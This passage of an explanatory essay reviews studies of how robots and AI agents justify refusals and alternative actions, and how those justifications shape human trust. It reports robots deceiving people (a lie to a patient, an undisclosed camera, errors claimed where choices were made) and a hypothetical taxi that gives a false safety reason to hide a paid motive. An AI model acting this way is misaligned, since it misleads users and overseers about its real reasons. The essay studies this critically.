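| "I cannot do that", with no reason | 20 |
| I would probably fail | 13 |

In 89% of cases, people chose an answer that included the moral reason. They preferred even a refusal with no reason to one that gave only the practical reason. But they divided almost evenly on whether Nao should add the practical reason to the moral one, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the movement made much difference. When Nao had only a 10% chance of failing, a weak reason to refuse, 37 of the 97 still chose the answer with both reasons.

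Hanson and colleagues had expected a trade-off. If Nao says only that throwing coffee is wrong, the listener may assume it can throw accurately. If it says only that it would miss, the listener may assume it would throw the coffee if it could hit the target. People who wanted both reasons said they wanted to know what the robot can do, or hoped hearing both would discourage the person from asking again. Others thought the practical reason weakened the moral one, since a robot's accuracy shouldn't decide whether it throws a drink at someone.

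The experiment may have made the practical reason look less useful than it is, because participants had read beforehand what Nao could and couldn't do. They also generally considered the requests wrong, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 even when the cup was empty. The study measured which answer people liked, but not whether the answers changed their trust in the robot.

Suppose the shopping robot's owner asks why it didn't walk out with a safe that it hadn't paid for and that was bolted to the floor. The robot checks whether an alternative is possible before it considers the rules, so it would give the unpopular answer that this was impossible, without mentioning the rules. The owner could reasonably conclude that only the bolts had prevented a theft.

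Reversing the two checks would not be enough to fix this, because the robot finds out which rules an alternative breaks by planning a trip, and no possible trip has it carrying out a safe it can't lift. But a program could compare the formulas directly. "Leave with the safe without having bought it" contradicts the ban on shoplifting regardless of what the robot can lift, so the program could detect the conflict without a plan and explain both that the robot can't lift the safe and that taking it would be shoplifting.

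### Conflicting requests at home

A household robot may have to choose between two people's instructions. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, described six such situations to 162 people online. In one, a user comes home with groceries and tells the robot to put them on the kitchen counter. Another household member has told it to keep the counter clear because of wet paint, so the robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table.

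Each person read one story in four versions. In the first, the robot did nothing and said nothing. In the other three, it took the same alternative action each time but explained it in different amounts of detail. People also wrote about whether the action was appropriate and whether the explanation helped.

| What the robot did | What it explained | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
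| nothing | nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| an alternative | the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58% |
| an alternative | the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| an alternative | the reasons for the conflict and for the alternative | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust was higher in all three versions with an alternative than in the first, and higher with detailed reasons than with only the type of conflict. The online study had no version in which the robot acted without explaining, so it can't show how much of the first improvement came from the explanation. (The 13.5% who found a non-existent explanation helpful suggest that some people answer generously.)

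The robot did the same thing in the last three versions, yet the share of responses that called its action appropriate rose from under half to over three quarters. This could be a sensible reaction, since "Your request conflicted with an existing rule" leaves the user wondering which rule, while knowing about the wet paint makes the kitchen table an obvious choice. But a false claim about wet paint would have had the same effect on someone who couldn't see the counter.

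Participants judged some actions inappropriate even when the robot had good reasons for them. In one story, the robot could not walk the dogs, so it opened the back door and let them out. Across the versions in which the robot acted, 65% of participants considered this inappropriate, compared with 11% for the groceries. They worried about burglars and about the dogs getting lost. In another story, the robot was not allowed to clean the table and cleaned the counter instead, because it had learned the user's routine. This explanation itself caused some of the concern, because people wanted to know how the robot had learned the routine.

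Lee and colleagues then invited 24 people to talk to a real robot about stories involving risks to safety, privacy or the user's time. Of the eight who considered the safety risks, seven called them severe and five thought the robot shouldn't try an alternative on its own. This fits the experiment with Pepper. People accept a good reason for moving the groceries after the fact, but they want the robot to stop and ask when they could be harmed.

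### Agents that give each other reasons

A robot could also choose its reasons to suit the listener's values. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates this with a system called Exanna. In its example, Bella isn't wearing a mask at the office because the risk of infection is low and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella mentions the low risk but not the eczema.

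In the simulation, 200 agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Half valued only health and half valued only freedom. When two agents met, each decided whether to wear a mask and gave a reason in the form of a rule, such as "no risk, and I am with a colleague, so no mask". An Exanna agent removed any private fact from its reason unless the fact related to its own values or the other agent's. Agents in one comparison group shared everything they knew, and agents in another shared their complete rules.

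| Average result | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Payoff, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept back | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |

The differences are statistically significant, but the gain in acceptance is small, at two more reasons accepted in every hundred. The paper calls it a large effect because its measure divides the gain by the variation between runs, and simulated runs vary very little. It also prints identical effect sizes for acceptance and payoff, which is probably a copying error. Payoff rose partly because agents whose reasons were rejected learned to give up their own goals more often.

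No humans took part, and the simulated listeners differ from people in two ways. A listener adds the facts it hears to its beliefs, works out what it would have done, and accepts the reason only if it would have done the same. It therefore can't respect the reason for a decision it disagrees with, whereas people in the experiments on justification did. It also believes whatever it hears, so an agent that lied about the risk of infection could win acceptance as easily as an honest one.

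An explanation can mislead even when the speaker is honest in choosing which reasons to give. If Bella's eczema would lead her to go without a mask even at a higher risk of infection, the reason she gave Alice is true but won't help Alice predict what she will do when infections rise. A shopping robot would create the same problem if it didn't mention one of its rules because its owner didn't care about that rule.

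### Trust that a robot has not earned

If justifications make people trust a robot more, they can also make people trust a robot that does not deserve it. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023) warns that a robot may repair trust effectively even if it cannot do the task better next time, and that people will then rely on it when they should not.

In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, the partner recovered more trust by reporting an error than by admitting a choice. A company that adjusted its robots' answers to maximise trust ratings would therefore produce robots that describe deliberate risks as accidents. Humans may be similarly tempted to deny deliberate wrongdoing. *I don't believe you* (Sebo, 2019) describes a study of a tax accountant accused of deliberately filing false returns. People trusted the accountant more after a denial that blamed office politics than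 after an apology.

A justification is also easy to find. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) reports that people could offer reasons in defence of three deceptive robots. One lied to a patient, and people said that the lie had spared the patient pain. Another, a housecleaning robot, had a camera that nobody had been told about. It was the hardest to defend, but some people suggested that it might be filming for security, according to PsyPost's *Robots that lie*. If people can think of a respectable norm to justify a hidden camera, a program that searches for one after the fact will usually find one.

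A robot's sincere appeal to a norm doesn't show that its decision was good. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) points out that people often follow norms they don't endorse, or accept norms that work against their own needs. A robot that learned its norms by watching people could cite one accurately while following a rule that hardly anyone wants.

Listeners can protect themselves to some extent by rejecting reasons that sound implausible. In an experiment reported in 2026 by Vonasch and others, a robot offered people a cookie along with two dollars, and justified this by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends. People found the reason implausible from a robot, though not from a human, which lowered their trust and made them less likely to accept. But a false reason can sound plausible, so listeners could still believe a taxi that invented a road closure. *New research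 reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) also describes a study in which trust in an AI's moral advice depended on how well its style matched the seriousness of the situation.

None of these experiments compared a true justification with a false one worded the same way. The cookie study varied how plausible a reason was, and Kox and colleagues varied whether the partner reported an error or a choice. Pepper's reason was false in every version, because a person was operating the robot and it had no next task, but participants had no way to find out.

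The evidence on whether decisions were *sound* is only slightly better. The largest experiments included people who disagreed with the robot, but in a real dilemma disagreement doesn't make either side wrong. Nao was right to refuse every time. Only the household stories included clearly poor decisions, such as letting the dogs out, and people noticed them. However, Lee and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the stories differed in many other ways.

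A direct test of whether people can use counterfactual answers to catch a false justification would need two taxis that behave identically in the hurricane and give the same justification, "Your safety came first". One taxi ranks safety above its duty to the passenger. The other heads for the shelter because the shelter's owner pays for every car that parks there. A passenger who hears only the justification should trust both equally, even though the second taxi's justification is false. But if the passenger could also ask what each taxi would have done in fine weather, and a planner computed the answers from the rules the taxis actually follow, the second taxi would reply that it would still have gone to the shelter. The test would compare passengers' trust in each taxi with and without that question.
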